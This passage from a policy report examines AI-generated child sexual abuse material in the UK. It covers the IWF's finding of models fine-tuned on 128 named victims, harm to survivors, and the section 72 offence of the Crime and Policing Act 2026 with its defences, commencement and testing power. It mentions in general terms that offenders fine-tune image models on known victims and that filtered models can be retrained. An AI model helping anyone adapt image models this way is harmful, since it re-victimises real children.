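The evidence on how people use the models looks more encouraging. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) compares three generations of Stable Diffusion and finds a strong association between filtering explicit images from the training data and less explicit use of the model, though changes in design or in users' preferences may also have contributed. This is compatible with the laboratory results, since filtering can discourage casual misuse even if it cannot stop someone prepared to retrain the model. Some of the difference may also come from people staying with the older versions, in which case filtering has moved the explicit use elsewhere without reducing it.

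*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) cites some evidence that carefully selecting training data can make a model harder to retrain for harm, but adds that many older, unfiltered models remain readily available. This evidence comes from language models and may not apply to image models. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI CSAM, treats it as an open problem whether removing nearly all of the dangerous images, say 99.9%, would be enough. Researchers cannot lawfully generate CSAM to find out, so it is not yet clear how anyone could test a model exhaustively.

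## Models trained on known victims and the law against them, 2024 to 2026

Offenders retrain image models to make new images of one real child whose abuse is already on record. Sexton has pointed to these models to explain why AI CSAM harms people even when nobody took a photograph.

In October 2023 Sexton told the Associated Press that there was a "massive demand" for more images of children who had already been abused, possibly years before. On 27 March 2025 he gave evidence to the committee of MPs examining the Crime and Policing Bill, where Alex Davies-Jones, a justice minister, asked him what effect the imagery had on children. According to the IWF's account, he answered that offenders collect images of particular victims, and that the new tools let them create more and complete their collections. He said it was "not a victimless crime", because the IWF had in one instance found 128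 models, each trained on a specific victim.

### Where the figure of 128 comes from

The number dates from July 2024, when the IWF updated its study of AI CSAM. The IWF's *The horror and the heartbreak* (2024) reported that a dark-web forum user had shared an anonymous webpage with links to fine-tuned models for 128 named victims. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives nearly the same account. Sexton's version is a little stronger, because he said the IWF had "found" the models rather than links to them.

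Neither written account mentions analysts opening or trying each model. A full check would have been problematic, since the surest way to learn whether such a model works is to make CSAM with it. The figure is therefore best read as the number of victims for whom models were offered on one page at one time. It doesn't show how many people downloaded them or how many similar models existed elsewhere. Still, a page covering 128 people is good evidence that the practice had gone well beyond isolated experiments.

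In December 2025 analysts saw 202 models on a single forum. This probably should not be read as growth from the earlier figure. The total includes other kinds of model as well as those of known victims, and it comes from a forum rather than a page of links, so the two figures cannot show a trend in either direction. The IWF had also found other kinds in 2024, including models of child celebrities.

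### The harm to people whose abuse is on record

One survivor affected is a woman the IWF calls Olivia. Police rescued her in 2013, when she was a young child, and images of her abuse have circulated ever since. In July 2024, when she was entering her twenties, the IWF reported that its analysts had found a model for making new abuse images of her. Anyone could download the model for free, and it was legal in the UK at the time.

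Hash lists do little to protect a known victim from such a model, because every picture it makes is new. Deleting all of those pictures would not stop the model from making more. Offenders train these models on collections of old images that hotlines have tried for years to eradicate, so any collection still in circulation could be used to train another model.

Adults in this position have told the IWF that knowing their images are still circulating is a torment, and that many are terrified of being recognised. Their testimony does not measure how much AI has added to the distress, but it seems likely to add some, because survivors cannot know how many new images exist or what they show.

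In their 2025 review, *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff reject the view that this material is fundamentally less harmful because it seems to have no direct victim. The harms they list include the renewed victimisation of survivors, images of children who had not previously been abused, grooming, sexual extortion, and the normalisation of abuse. They also argue that the material may draw some people into offending, and caution against treating it as a safer substitute for photographs of real abuse.

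The evidence for these harms varies in strength. It is very hard to study whether AI images lead some people towards abusing children or divert others from it. A known victim is harmed either way, because the pictures are of her and the model exists because somebody recorded her abuse. Even a person who saw some merit in the argument that AI images substitute for abuse would have trouble applying it to the models Sexton described.

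His phrase "not a victimless crime" is well supported for those models. It is less conclusive for images of invented children, where the objection has to rest on the other harms in the review or on what went into the training data. Both kinds of image are illegal in the UK, so the distinction has little effect on whether someone has broken the law, but it does affect how strongly the example of the 128 supports an argument about AI CSAM as a whole.

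### What Sexton expected from a new offence

In July 2024 the IWF asked for a law against building models of victims. Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, announced new offences the following February, and Sexton welcomed them when he gave evidence. Until then, he told MPs, offenders could freely share both the models and the guides to using them, which together made a "DIY child sexual abuse generation tool". He hoped the new clauses would make it possible to have this material taken down and would "remove some of the ambiguity" online about what was legal. The IWF quotes him as saying that this ambiguity sometimes leads people to do things they would not have done if they had known they were illegal.

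That last claim is plausible for people on the fringes, such as someone who finds a model on an ordinary website and assumes it must therefore be legal. It is less plausible for members of dark-web forums, who already know that the images they trade are illegal. Sexton gave no figures for either group. Takedown is the more realistic of his two hopes because it does not depend on changing anyone's mind.

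In 2023, the IWF had thought the legal status of altered models complicated, and Sexton had said that nobody could regulate what people do on their own computers. His later support for a ban on possessing such models is mostly consistent with that remark. The ban lets police bring a charge once they have seized a computer, and it gives a hotline grounds to ask a host to remove a file before more people download it, but it does not let police see into private computers. The ban on abuse images, which offenders also keep at home, works in much the same way.

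The legal difficulty also became smaller once ministers aimed the offence at models tailored for abuse and left general-purpose tools alone.

### The CSA image-generator offence

Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 inserts the new offence into the Sexual Offences Act 2003 for England and Wales, and the next two sections make equivalent changes for Northern Ireland and Scotland. It prohibits making or adapting a "thing" to create CSA images or facilitate their creation, and possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing.

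A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. This definition is wide enough to cover a complete model, a small add-on file, and a website that sells access to a tailored model without handing over the weights. In Scotland, "CSA images" covers only photographs and pseudo-photographs. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, it also covers prohibited images such as drawings.

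This wording avoids the old question of whether a file of weights counts as a copy of a photograph. Prosecutors must show what somebody made or adapted the file to do, but not that it represents any particular picture. Harriet Cross, who spoke for the Conservative opposition in committee, supported the broad wording for a similar reason. She said it would prevent offenders from escaping through technical arguments, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2025).

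The new offence carries up to five years in prison, compared with three for possessing a "paedophile manual", an offence that the Act extends to guides on making AI CSAM. Making an indecent image of a child, which includes downloading one, carries up to ten years, so someone who trained a model on abuse images they had downloaded would usually have committed a more serious offence already. The new offence probably matters most for people who hold, sell or pass on a finished model without having any of the images it was trained on. Jess Phillips, then a Home Office minister, told the committee that offenders were making significant profits from selling such models.

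Under the Act, a person charged with possession has a defence if they can show that someone sent them the file unasked and that they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A person accused of possessing or supplying a generator has a defence if they can show that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. Another defence covers preventing, detecting or investigating crime, and the IWF already relies on this kind of defence when it handles images. The intelligence agencies and Ofcom also have defences for carrying out their functions. The general defence for victims of trafficking and slavery does not apply.

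Internet companies have separate protection, which bears most directly on Sexton's hope for takedown. A host is not liable for storing a user's file if it did not know that the file was a CSA image-generator and promptly removes it on finding out. Once the IWF has told a company about such a file, and the company knows the IWF is right, it must act quickly or risk prosecution. Directors and managers can be personally liable if the company commits the offence with their consent or connivance. These rules should work well on mainstream hosting sites with a business to protect, but they give much less leverage over an anonymous host on the dark web.

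### Why base models fall outside it

A general-purpose image model can be part of a system for making CSAM without being a CSA image-generator. The offence depends on what someone made or adapted a tool for, and the ability to produce illegal images is not enough. For example, the developers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 made it to produce pictures of all kinds, so having the original file remains lawful, but the offence would cover an add-on tailored to a known victim and stored in the same folder.

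The government intended the offence to be narrow. Its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models specifically to improve their ability to make CSAM. A wider offence would have put many artists, researchers and hobbyists at risk of prosecution for owning ordinary software.

The Act will be harder to apply when someone adapts a model for several uses, only one of them criminal, or when offenders come to favour a model that its maker intended for another purpose. The Act does not require the abusive purpose to be the only or main one. The courts will have to decide how strong the link to abuse must be, and in many cases the evidence will probably be what the maker wrote about the model or trained it on. Models of known victims are among the easiest cases, because it is difficult to imagine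 an innocent reason for training a model on recordings of abuse.

### Royal Assent and commencement

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but the image-generator offence in section 72 takes effect only when the Home Secretary appoints a date by regulations. It is not among the provisions that section 255 brings into force automatically after two months. The Scottish ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice appoint the dates for their own versions, so the offence could begin at different times in different parts of the UK.

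Some provisions of the Act came into force on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a briefing for police forces by the law firm DWF. In late August the official online text still marked section 72, which outlaws the models on the page of 128 victims, as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. The IWF had reported that page more than two years earlier.

Other jurisdictions mainly regulate images. US federal law covers computer-made sexual images that appear to show an identifiable child, which should include most of what a model of a known victim produces. Images of children who do not exist are harder to prosecute there, because in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on "virtual" material under the First Amendment, although prosecutors can still use obscenity law. Since January 2026, Texas has also forbidden developing or distributing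 an AI system with the sole intent of producing such images. "Sole intent" is a narrower test than the British "made or adapted", and the Texas rule does not mention possession. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse also focuses on images, but in June 2025 the European Parliament voted for a revision that would cover AI systems designed or adapted primarily for these crimes, which is closer to the UK's approach.

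### Permission to test, and no duty to

The offence does not cover base models, so any protection at that stage has to come from their developers, who could not lawfully generate CSAM to test their safeguards. According to a government memorandum published by UK Parliament, developers therefore cannot identify when their safeguards fail or verify that a fix has worked.

The Bill already contained a power for ministers to authorise tests, but only for investigating CSA image-generators. In November 2025 the government replaced that power with a broader one, under which regulations can give authorised testers a defence to the relevant offences. Hanson (2025) set out the change in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. The new power also covers testing for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent. The government named AI developers and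 charities such as the IWF as possible testers in its press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that the aim was to let them assess models before release.

That timing is valuable for an open-weight model, but testing the model only as it stands could make it seem safer than it is. A tester would also need to find out how easily someone could retrain it.

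The power also lets developers decide whether to test their models, and those with the weakest safeguards seem the least likely to volunteer. The BBC reported that some campaigners wanted the government to do more. The IWF has called for compulsory checks before release. After Sexton's evidence in March 2025, it said it would press for "robust" safety-by-design provisions in the separate AI Bill it was then expecting.

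Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who has long campaigned on children's safety online, proposed a duty in this Bill instead. Her amendment 209, in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Second Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), would have made risk assessment compulsory. The government's own amendments to the same clauses, which the Lords debated on 2 March 2026, only tidied the wording. One rewrote the core of the offence around the words "make or adapt", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, told peers that the changes did not modify the policy behind the offences, according to Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

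Section 72 as enacted contains no duty to assess risk. The government chose to punish people who tailor models for abuse and to give willing developers a lawful way to test models. Compulsory checks would have put some of the burden on publishers of base models, which neither measure does. Such checks would come too late for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and would be hard to enforce against a developer with no presence in the UK, but they could apply to a new open-weight model while its developer still held the only copy.
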